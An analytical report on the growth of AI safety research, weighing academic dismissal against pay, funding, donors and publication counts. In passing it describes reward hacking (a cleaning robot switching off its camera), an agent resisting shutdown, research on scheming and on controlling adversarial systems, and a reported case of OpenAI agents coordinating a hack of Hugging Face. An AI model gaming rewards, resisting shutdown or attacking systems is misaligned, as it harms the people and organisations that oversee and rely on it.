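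These interviews took place in late 2025, and not all of the reasons apply to the moves of 2015 and 2016. A university laboratory could still train a language model then with a handful of chips, and MIRI's logic problems needed no large computers. Computing power and access to models therefore explain the growth of company teams around 2020 much better than the first departures. Pay is a more likely explanation for the early moves, since the gap between a small grant and a company salary was already wide.

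Freedom also attracted researchers to companies. In the early 2010s DeepMind offered people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than universities could. Hodson writes that its research programme attracted hundreds of experts partly because it was free from the pressures of academia. For most of them, those pressures would have meant teaching and grant applications. Hilton found OpenAI "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure when he worked there.

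Dismissal could have influenced where researchers worked by affecting prestige, even if nobody mentioned it. If professors thought little of alignment, a job at DeepMind could protect a researcher's reputation in a way that a post at MIRI could not. The researcher would truthfully say that they had joined for the colleagues and the prestige, and an interviewer would record that industry had attracted them.

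### A field that built its own institutions

The field's early donors also affected where people worked. Thiel backed MIRI and DeepMind and helped fund OpenAI. Musk also invested in DeepMind, as Legg mentions, then paid for the Future of Life Institute's grants and co-chaired OpenAI. Two technology investors were thus involved in most of the early institutions, and they were used to starting companies. A donor can set up a nonprofit in a few months, but needs a university's consent to create a professorship in a subject its computer scientists have barely heard of.

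Campos and Schiff describe a deliberate turn towards industry in 2015 and 2016. New leaders from effective altruism, including Amodei, Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, wanted influence over companies and policymakers, because a handful of companies did most of the research that would determine how AI developed. This strategy would have made sense even if every professor had been friendly to AI safety.

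People in the movement still disagree about the strategy. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI argue that it helped the company speed up AI, and therefore the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, slightly earlier or from other people, and that the grant gave the foundation a say in how the company approached safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, just as any claim about the op-eds' effect depends on what would have happened without them.

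The community also built substitutes for much of what a university department provides. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four of its activities: building a community online through forums and career advice, forecasting AI's progress, publishing safety research, and holding prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and have united several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked with her co-authors, stresses in its description of the research that members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

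Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student interested in AI ethics. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. No professor discourages or helps the student. The story is an illustration rather than data, but it shows how someone could end up in industry without being rejected by academics, because the community was easier to find than an academic supervisor.

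Their study is better evidence of how the community sustained itself than of why it developed separately from academia. Some of what they describe also came too late to explain developments in the 2010s. The FTX Future Fund, a large source of grants and one of their main examples of the community's growing reach, operated only in 2022.

Campos and Schiff give a plausible account of how the field began. People worried about AI risk organised themselves before academics took up the subject, so donors had no degree programmes, credentials or established researchers to guide them. Donors paid for online courses, research forums and training programmes because somebody had to provide them. Much of the community's culture formed on the forum LessWrong in the late 2000s and early 2010s, years before Ng, Brooks or Crawford commented on AI risk.

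The AI safety community first built its own institutions because universities ignored the subject, but it got used to working separately and came to like it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on somebody he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Krueger heard similar reasons for not publishing in the usual venues, such as already working with everyone worth talking to. The op-eds may have confirmed the community's low opinion of outside experts, but it already had its own institutions by then.

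### The cost in scrutiny

A field that relies on its own forums loses some criticism from people who don't share its assumptions. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, complained to the publication Transformer about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies what goes on inside trained networks. They said the newcomers sometimes "reinvent" methods that others had already published. Another group compared studies of scheming by AI systems to the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. This second group wanted stronger evidence about scheming because they thought it was a serious risk.

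The Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish, also restricts membership. Authors join by earning the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This keeps the quality of discussion high, but it also makes it easy to exclude outsiders who think the whole approach is wrong.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides the most direct measurement, but its sample is small. It examined ten alignment papers for five signs of rigour. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With no cases in ten, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is 1.96² ÷ (10 + 1.96²), or about 28%, so independent checking could still be fairly common without appearing in the sample. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations properly.

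Navaie coded the papers alone and was arguing for a new code of research practice, so someone else should check the coding. The study also doesn't compare these papers with ordinary machine learning papers, and researchers in that field seldom wait for independent replication either. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether separation from academia caused the lack of checking or whether alignment researchers share the habits of the wider field.

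Academic review was flawed. The ICML conference recently had to condemn reviewers who handed their work to ChatGPT, and many researchers read the important papers on social media long before a conference accepts them. Safety researchers who published on forums gave up a check that was slow and rather random, but was made by people with no stake in their conclusions.

Company researchers face a different check, which is internal review. By 2019 some at DeepMind were complaining to Hodson that they needed layers of approval before submitting a paper, because the company feared scaring the public with talk of AGI. From about 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances,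 not on whether the research was right. The same person said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since few want to spend months on a paper the company may never release.

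## Did academic publishing on safety stall or change its wording?

Publishing on AI safety did not stall, although very little of it was the kind of work that critics had dismissed. Most counts rise throughout the years they cover, and the only fall, in 2020, is small and has several ordinary explanations. The wording did change. An influential 2016 paper presented safety as practical problems in machine learning, partly in answer to critics, and some researchers who worried about advanced AI left that concern out of their papers. This makes safety papers hard to count, because the total depends on whether one classifies them by topic or by the researchers' motive.

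### Counting by motive

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* gives the narrowest count. They released this list of research in December 2020, partly to help donors assess organisations. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The list includes a paper only if concern about the safety of such AI directly motivated it, and leaves out papers that researchers would probably have written anyway.

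They found 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020. That fall of 10 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about √(92 + 82), or 13. Papers from organisations with a declared focus on safety fell from 73 to 50, so papers from everybody else rose from 19 to 32. If scorn had been driving people away, one would expect the reverse, because a lecturer in an ordinary department had less protection from colleagues' scorn than someone at a safety institute. The figures for outside papers are rough, however, because most of those papers could be found only by searching literature reviews.

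The fall at the safety organisations doesn't look much like an effect of stigma either. The Center for Human-Compatible AI and FHI, both at universities, produced fewer technical papers, but so did DeepMind and OpenAI. By then, MIRI no longer published its research by default. The list also came out before the end of the year, and some organisations may not yet have heard about their own researchers' latest papers. The count including blog posts rose from 125 items in 2019 to 161 in 2020. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic as a cause, but conference papers on policy and forecasting had increased. They found no convincing explanation and warned readers not to conclude much from the data.

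The same list allows a rough check on earlier years. From 2016 to 2020, the safety organisations produced about 360 formal publications, including those on policy and forecasting. Subtracting the 123 technical papers of 2019 and 2020 leaves about 237. If the organisations had already been producing 73 technical papers a year from 2016 to 2018, those would make up 219 of the 237, leaving only about 18 publications on policy and forecasting in all five years. The real number was almost certainly higher, so technical output in 2019 was probably above its earlier average.

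### Counting by topic

*The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, or 5,000 a year on average. That average is more than 50 times Riedel and Deibel's figure for 2019, a gap so large that the two counts hardly seem to describe the same field. The annual number of articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year, but safety still made up only 2% of all AI research. The revised figures in ETO's *AI safety* are almost the same, at 31,270 articles and 313% growth.

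ETO trained a model to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges that the model sometimes picks up articles that don't belong. The prominent clusters of articles include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a system's training data. These are real dangers, but nobody was ridiculing the people who studied them. Kate Crawford wanted more work on discrimination, and Andrew Ng's remark about Mars wasn't about data poisoning.

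Growth in fairness papers is therefore weak evidence about whether dismissal deterred work on advanced AI. Dismissal could even have increased their number. If a professor persuaded a student to study biased hiring software instead of superintelligence, the narrow count would fall by one paper and the broad count would stay the same. The broad count is also so large that the loss would be hard to detect. If dismissal had prevented half of the papers that would otherwise have been on Riedel and Deibel's list for 2019, the missing 92 papers would have added less than 2% to ETO's average year, which is probably less than the error in its classifier.

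Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is discrimination or catastrophe. They think this would lead researchers and officials to judge each project on its merits. The definition may be useful for organising the field, but it is a poor basis for measuring the effect of commentary that praised one half of the field and mocked the other, because it counts both halves together.

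Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a number in between, 383 papers. They searched two large databases in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed down about 2,800 candidates. To be included, a paper had to state a need for safe AI and offer something useful beyond a single application. The yearly number had been rising since 2016, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data. The least common of their eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether an AI system would let people correct it.

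### Safety and ethics at the same conferences

A better test would compare safety with another young subject that critics had not dismissed, using papers from the same venues. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) makes this possible, although its purpose was to show that safety researchers neglect harm to Black people. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and ordinary reliability work went into a separate class.

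| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety papers at ten conferences rose from 34 in 2020 to an average of 63 a year in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that the dip in Riedel and Deibel's list was not the start of a stall. The two methods also give fairly similar estimates of how small the field was in 2020. Riedel and Deibel's list has 82 technical papers from that year, not counting blog posts, compared with the 34 at the conferences.

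Safety research looks weaker when compared with AI ethics. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020, more than nine for every safety paper. The specialist ethics conferences accepted only 138 papers of any kind that year, so at least 180 of the ethics papers must have appeared at the same machine learning and language conferences that accepted at most 34 papers on safety. Fairness researchers had also founded their own conference. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), safety researchers still had only workshops and panels at meetings run by others in 2021.

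The slowdown hypothesis predicts this, and it is the best support for that hypothesis in the publication record, but it isn't strong. Fairness researchers could study software that courts and employers were already using, and a journalists' investigation of software used in pretrial detention had shown the public why fairness mattered. Silva's ethics class also includes privacy, an older subject that supplied more than a fifth of its papers. In 2020 there were few highly capable systems to align, and a paper on keeping a simulated robot from crashing would probably have counted as reliability, whatever its author was worried about.

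### Universities, companies and forums

Academics wrote most of the safety papers in recent years, but companies wrote a somewhat larger share of these than of other AI papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI research at selected universities and companies from January 2020 to March 2025. It lists 795 academic and 383 corporate papers on safety and reliability, so academics wrote 67% of them. Academics wrote 74% of the remaining 8,261 papers.

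Mild displacement could explain the seven-point gap, but so could the counting rules, which include research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI. Leaving out about 100 corporate items on safety would raise the academic share to 74%. In any case, the figures start in 2020, after most of the dismissive commentary, and include reliability research that few people objected to.

Some of the growth took place outside peer review. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) counts preprints and Alignment Forum articles together, and finds fewer than 20 a year in 2017 and more than 400 by 2022. That is growth of at least 80% a year, compared with 33% for ETO's broad count. Riedel and Deibel's figures for 2020 fit the same pattern, with conference papers down and blog posts up. Researchers may have been avoiding reviewers who thought little of the subject. But posts are quicker to write and usually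 shorter, so 400 of them represent much less research than 400 conference papers.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) did more than any other paper to change how researchers described safety. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

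| Problem | What goes wrong in the design | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers only the task | Break a vase that stands in its way |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy loophole | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective often is too expensive | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
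| Safe exploration | The robot has to learn by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the training data | Clean an office with methods meant for a factory |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes five problems. The first two, negative side effects and reward hacking, start from a wrong objective, a long-standing concern of Stuart Russell's. In the third, scalable oversight, the designers know what they want but cannot check the robot's behavior often enough. In the last two, safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right and the harm comes from how the robot learns.

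The problems were concrete because each came with possible solutions and experiments. To limit side effects, for example, designers could subtract a penalty from a robot's reward when it changes the room. The robot would maximise R − λd(s, b), where R is its reward for the task, d is the distance between the room's state s and a baseline b, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose moving a box earns 10 points, and going around a vase loses 1 point for the extra time. Without the side-effect penalty, the robot goes straight through and breaks the vase, because that scores 10 instead of 9. If λ is 1 and a broken vase counts as a distance of 3, the straight route scores 7, so the robot goes around.

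Choosing the baseline b is difficult. If b is the room as the robot found it, a person who drinks a cup of coffee also moves the room away from the baseline, and the robot has a reason to stop them. Amodei and colleagues saw this and suggested comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is also hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

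*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* explained its approach by noting that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly chosen objectives. It argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision. For that complaint it cited Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both written critical responses to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This is direct evidence that critics influenced the paper's framing. However, these two critics had responded to the book in detail and did not write the best-known op-eds, most of which came later.

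"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also distances itself somewhat from the older safety groups. It places FHI and MIRI in a "Futurist Community", describes MIRI's work as more philosophical, and notes that neither had focused much on modern machine learning. The connections were still visible to anyone who read to the end. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky, thanked Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, and disclosed that a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme had supported Paul Christiano. They also expected the work to be useful against short-term and long-term risks.

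In an interview later that year, Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*, Amodei said the scenarios that worried Bostrom were much like the paper's five problems in a system more powerful than humans. He called his disagreement with the existing safety community "more tactical". He wanted to be able to guess how a system might fail, test the guess and try again, which nobody could do with a superintelligence.

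The reception was better than Amodei had expected. News stories carried headlines about Google getting practical, and Oren Etzioni told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought much of Etzioni's scepticism had been about vagueness, since nobody had explained how to work on long-term risk. His interviewer, Ariel Conn, had noticed something similar at the White House workshops that summer. Researchers insisted that talks stick to short-term issues, then described control and transparency problems in their own systems that would also matter for advanced AI.

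### Leaving advanced AI out

Riedel and Deibel assumed that some researchers hid their motives, or at least didn't advertise them. Their rules allowed papers that never mention transformative AI, because they did not want to penalise authors who had left it out "for appearance reasons". They admitted that judging motive this way is subjective. They did not estimate how many authors had done it, so the rule shows only that two people who knew the field well thought the practice common enough to plan for.

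*TAI safety research*, a sample of 50 labelled entries from the database, contains several likely cases of changed wording. Stuart Armstrong of FHI introduced a 2010 report on making an AI indifferent to its own destruction with a description of a person with "their finger on a detonator". A 2018 paper by Victoria Krakovna, DeepMind's Shane Legg and three others opens with the question of how to design agents that "avoid unnecessary disruptions to their environment". Both entries are labelled as transformative AI safety, although nothing in the second abstract would look odd to a robotics engineer.

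The contrast is between two kinds of publication as well as two periods, since Armstrong wrote an institute's report and Krakovna's group wrote for a workshop. The sample also includes one text whose apparent subject changed although its wording did not. Jacob Steinhardt had written a technical post on what goes wrong when a statistical model's assumptions are false. The Alignment Forum republished it in 2018 in a series on teaching AI systems human values, with an editor's note explaining the connection. Without the note, most readers would have taken the post for ordinary statistics.

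Even insiders had trouble telling which papers were motivated by concern about transformative AI. In the discussion under the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of its makers called papers by Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and thought they would probably have existed even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Hendrycks did worry about it, and he and his co-authors wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with sceptical academics in mind. Either his concern had little effect on what those papers contained, or he disguised it well enough that a sympathetic reader missed it.

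This kind of disguise can make a growing field look as if it is shrinking. Suppose researchers wrote 50 papers out of concern about advanced AI in 2015, and 40 of them mentioned that concern. Four years later they wrote 100, but only 30 mentioned it. A search for "superintelligence" or a similar term would show a 25% drop, although the amount of research had doubled. The relabelled proposals that Open Philanthropy worried about would cause the opposite error, making the field look larger than it is by presenting ordinary work as safety research.

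### Better research or a hidden purpose?

The new wording was arguably an improvement that critics deserve some credit for. The demand for concrete problems led to claims that other people could test. For example, Krakovna's group studied side effects by running agents in small grid worlds, and found that existing penalties could give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by other agents. Amodei and colleagues had feared something similar. The group then separated the choice of baseline from the measure of distance, worked out which bad incentives came from each, and proposed a better version of both. Arguments about superintelligence had rarely led to results that others could check and build on within two or three years.

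The practical framing also let in people who did not share the old community's beliefs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may create resistance to safety measures among those who doubt the risk. Their review documents how many papers approach safety for other reasons, but it does not measure whether the existential framing drove anyone away. Practical problems can also be checked against real cases, unlike the thought experiment about a paperclip factory that takes over the universe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with one real case each, looking for aspects that the original framework doesn't deal with adequately.

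On a less friendly reading, researchers made the field respectable by hiding its purpose. Students, reviewers and critics who read only the conference papers might never have learned that some of the authors feared human extinction, and so had no chance to agree or disagree. In Vael Gates's 2022 interviews, most researchers had not heard of AI alignment, which is roughly what one would expect if the people working on it had been describing it as something else.

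Rewording could also have changed which problems researchers chose. A problem is easy to present as practical if it already has a small, present-day version, as side effects do, but some problems had no such version in 2016. Amodei and colleagues mention that an agent might keep a human from shutting it down and call this interesting in its own right, but do not pursue it. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found from 2020 to 2025, 14 were mainly about scheming and deception, and two were about controlling systems that might be working against their operators. Adding the papers on dangerous capabilities and biological risks brings the total to 28, or 1.3%.

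Silva counts too strictly in concluding that catastrophic risk is almost absent from the field's published research. Another 113 papers dealt with supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, and 37 with the theory of agents. Both subjects grew largely out of concern about advanced AI. Including these papers raises the share to about 8%, which is still small given that worry about catastrophic risk started the field.

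Whether safety publishing stalled or only changed its wording depends on the problem. The practical versions of side effects and reward hacking were the same problems on a smaller scale, so researchers could work on them without giving up the larger concern. Researchers who wanted a respectable example of deception or resistance to shutdown had to wait for systems capable of the behaviour. Fear of looking foolish may have kept some of them from starting sooner with theory or crude models, but they also had very little to experiment on.

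## Did academic safety work grow faster once leading experts changed their minds?

Academic publishing on AI safety sped up sharply around 2023, the year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio announced that they now feared advanced AI. But the number of full-time technical safety researchers kept growing at about its earlier rate, and nonprofits seem to have gained far more of them than universities did. If dismissal had been the main obstacle, universities should have gained more researchers once two of the field's most famous researchers endorsed the concern. This is weak evidence, though, because ChatGPT, a lot of new funding and some alarming failures arrived in the same few years.

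### Who changed, and who did not

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He had also assumed that networks would improve by becoming more like brains. Because of large language models, he came to think that digital networks might already learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a network can share what each one learns.

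Bengio had heard the arguments for years, and his institute had accepted a grant for safety research in 2017, but he expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries until ChatGPT changed his mind. He also blamed psychology, saying that researchers want to feel good about their work and find it hard to accept that it could end in catastrophe. Neither man treated ridicule as a major factor, though both were famous enough to have little to fear from it.

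On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it implied concern about extinction, whereas a researcher who cared only about reliable software could have signed the 2015 open letter.

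LeCun did not change his mind. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and later that month he and Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto. Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks also remained sceptical. Douglas Hofstadter, whose example Mitchell had used in 2019 to argue against superintelligence, said in 2023 that AI's progress terrified him.

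Most of the people who wrote the op-eds never took them back. Hinton had not been very dismissive to begin with. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he was already pessimistic about its effects. In 2023 the concern gained famous supporters while the dismissal continued, so we can't learn from the years since then what happens when dismissal stops.

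### Headcounts

The AI safety workforce grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to estimates collected in a forum thread, *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*. Technical research grew from about 300 to 600, and policy, governance and advocacy from about 100 to 500.

Doubling in three years means growing by 26% a year. In the same forum writer's model of the years before 2022, technical research grew by 28% a year, a rate that would have taken it from 300 in 2022 to about 630 by 2025. On these numbers, the endorsements of 2023 made no visible difference. The earlier rate is rough, because the model assumed that every organisation had grown steadily from nothing since its founding. A later version of the model gives 21%, so growth may have accelerated modestly.

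The fivefold rise outside technical research is partly due to a change in who was counted. Of the 489 people on the 2025 list, about 128 worked at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. One of these organisations is the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford co-founded.

Sorting the technical groups on the two lists by kind gives a rough split. It leaves out a duplicate entry in 2025 and 80 people in 2022 who belonged to none of the listed groups.

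| Kind of organisation | 2022 | 2025 | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 68 | 136 | 35% | 22% |
| Companies | 81 | 163 | 41% | 27% |
| Nonprofits | 48 | 264 | 24% | 43% |
| Government | 0 | 51 | 0% | 8% |

The university total doubled, mostly because the later list is more thorough. Of the 136 people, 76 were in groups founded in 2022 or earlier that the first list had missed, such as the 20 at Stanford's Center for AI Safety. Only one newly listed university group, with three people, was founded after 2022. Nonprofits founded after 2022 employed 126 people.

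Universities also lost two groups in 2024, Sam Bowman's at New York University and FHI at Oxford. FHI had made up half of the field ten years earlier. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring in 2020, and FHI closed despite the extinction statement.

However, these lists don't reliably show when professors change their minds. A computer scientist who switches from image recognition to alignment doesn't found an organisation, and may never use the label. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI complained that the 2025 list misses many academics for this reason, and that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The forum writer who made the estimates also suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new effective altruist organisations, but had no data to show it.

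The company figures are probably too low as well. The 2025 list includes 90 technical safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. If the four companies had 300, companies would account for about 45% of the technical field and universities about 17%.

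### Papers grew faster than groups

Conference papers are better evidence of what professors did. In Silva's count of ten leading conferences, the number of safety papers in 2023 was more than double the average of the previous two years, and it then more than tripled in 2024. Academics write about two-thirds of safety papers, so much of this growth must have come from universities. The slowdown hypothesis predicts this acceleration.

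The timing weakens that hypothesis, though. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, closed submissions in mid-May 2023, and ICML had closed in January. Most of the safety papers of 2023 were therefore finished before the extinction statement, and many before Hinton left Google. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, early enough to have inspired some of them. The endorsements, ChatGPT or both could have caused the much larger rise in 2024.

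Researchers can also publish papers within months of a shift in expert opinion, but it takes years for the number of academic jobs to change. A student who started a doctorate in autumn 2023 because Hinton had changed his mind will finish in about 2028 and could become a professor some time after that, so any full effect on universities is still to come.

### Twenty times as many applicants

Students' interest clearly grew. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that students looking for advisers had pushed some language researchers into mechanistic interpretability. So students can influence what professors study, even though professors can also keep students out of a subject.

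The best-known figure is for applications to MATS, a nonprofit programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that they had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by one of the programme's directors, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

Those rates help clarify the twentyfold rise. MATS had about 31 fellows in summer 2022, which implies only about 94 applicants. In summer 2025 it received 1,454 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Its director said about 7% of those were accepted, or roughly 100 people. If those 100 were 4.3% of everyone who started an application, about 2,400 people started one. That is about 25 times the 2022 estimate of 94 applicants, while the number of completed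 applications is about 15 times that estimate.

Most of the increase in completed MATS applications came between summer 2022 and summer 2024, when ChatGPT was released and leading experts changed their minds. MATS had 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026.

Far fewer people became researchers. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the number of researchers MATS trains and places grows by 25% a year, almost the same rate as the technical field as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites a report that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, so the programme loses few of the people it trains and is limited by how many it can take. Across the field, hiring managers complain most about a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors.

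In 2014, when MIRI complained that very few people were available, stigma that put off even a few students could have directly reduced the amount of research. By 2025 the field was turning away thousands of people, so a few more or fewer applicants made little difference. But it was short of mentors, and the missing mentors would mostly be people who started a doctorate between 2014 and 2019. If ridicule kept some of them out, it was still slowing the field ten years later, and an endorsement from Hinton could not replace them quickly.

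### Over a billion dollars

Private funding grew even faster than applications did after 2024. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. The foundation's own totals are much higher. The table shows what it committed to technical safety, security and field-building, and to biosecurity, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

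| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $30m |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m |
| 2026 | On course for more than $1bn | More than $150m so far |

The lower figure probably covers only published grants from one of the foundation's funds. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million to AI safety, more than a hundred times what the whole field spent in 2015.

Biosecurity is a useful comparison because no famous biologists dismissed the risk of pandemics in the late 2010s, so none had to change their minds in 2023. Yet the foundation's biosecurity giving also slightly more than doubled in 2025, and the foundation is expanding its work on global health and farm animals too. Most of the 2025 increase for AI therefore looks like part of a general expansion rather than a response to the subject becoming more respectable. The comparison is imperfect because fear that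 AI will help people make biological weapons is one reason to spend more on biosecurity.

In explaining the expansion, Emily Oehlsen, the foundation's president, mentions experts only to say that many of them now expect transformative AI sooner. Oehlsen's own forecasts had changed largely because of better models, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and daily use of AI. The foundation also expected new donors to arrive and wanted organisations to be ready to spend their money. None of this suggests that the foundation had been waiting for professors to approve, which fits how Open Philanthropy behaved in 2016.

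Little of the money had to go to universities. The largest grant Coefficient Giving names is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research gets more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI gets $68 million over three. The recipient most like a university is an institute that the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up with $10 million to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The foundation approved that grant 12 days after its first conversation with him.

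Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academic research, spent about $10 million on 27 AI safety grants in 2025. That is around 2% of the roughly $550 million that the funders in *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, gave that year. Some of the other funders also support professors, so the share going to universities is higher.

### Did the work come back?

The number of safety papers grew after leading experts changed their minds, but the new organisations were set up outside universities, and the largest grants went outside them too. If scorn had pushed safety research out of universities, one might have expected some of it to return.

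In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safe AI. He was one of the most cited scientists alive and had founded a large academic institute in Montreal, where no hiring committee could have stopped him working on alignment. Since he still wanted a separate nonprofit, another researcher's choice to work at one today is very weak evidence that universities are hostile to safety work. Researchers usually say they leave universities because of computing costs, salaries and speed, and these reasons had also grown stronger since 2019.

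China's example suggests that donors matter a good deal. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Chinese research groups working on frontier AI safety are concentrated at universities, and that it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers. It also cites a count by the consultancy Concordia AI of 57 Chinese papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Safety work seems able to grow inside universities when no foundation is offering $70 million to nonprofits.

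This doesn't rule out that the earlier dismissal pushed safety work out of universities, because institutions can outlast the reasons for building them. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 30 of them in universities, and each trains one newcomer who stays in the same kind of organisation. The field doubles to 200, with 60 in universities, so the university share stays at 30% however friendly professors become. Although a return to universities would have been good evidence of displacement, the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

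### Too many causes at once

The before-and-after test is less reliable because other things changed in 2023 along with expert opinion. Students began using AI every day, and those who wanted to study deception finally had capable systems to test. These changes alone could account for most of the new papers.

AI systems also began to fail in public. Coefficient Giving mentions that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge in public attention to AI risk that followed. That surge came too late to explain the foundation's very large funding in August, but earlier episodes of this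 kind may have influenced donors and students.

Funding for safety work also depends on AI's success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of leading safety donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn depend heavily on AI, on top of the money expected from AI company employees. A further $40 billion a year depended on two companies' stock-market listings, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Better models thus made the danger more believable and also made safety donors richer. They changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds too, so the reversals partly have the same cause as the growth in safety work.

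Some of the growth began too early for the best-known reversals to have caused it. According to the 2025 headcount, the numbers of technical groups and staff grew quickly from about 2020. By summer 2022, far more machine learning researchers wanted safety research given priority than in 2016. Governments were also preparing programmes before those reversals.

### Dismissal during the boom

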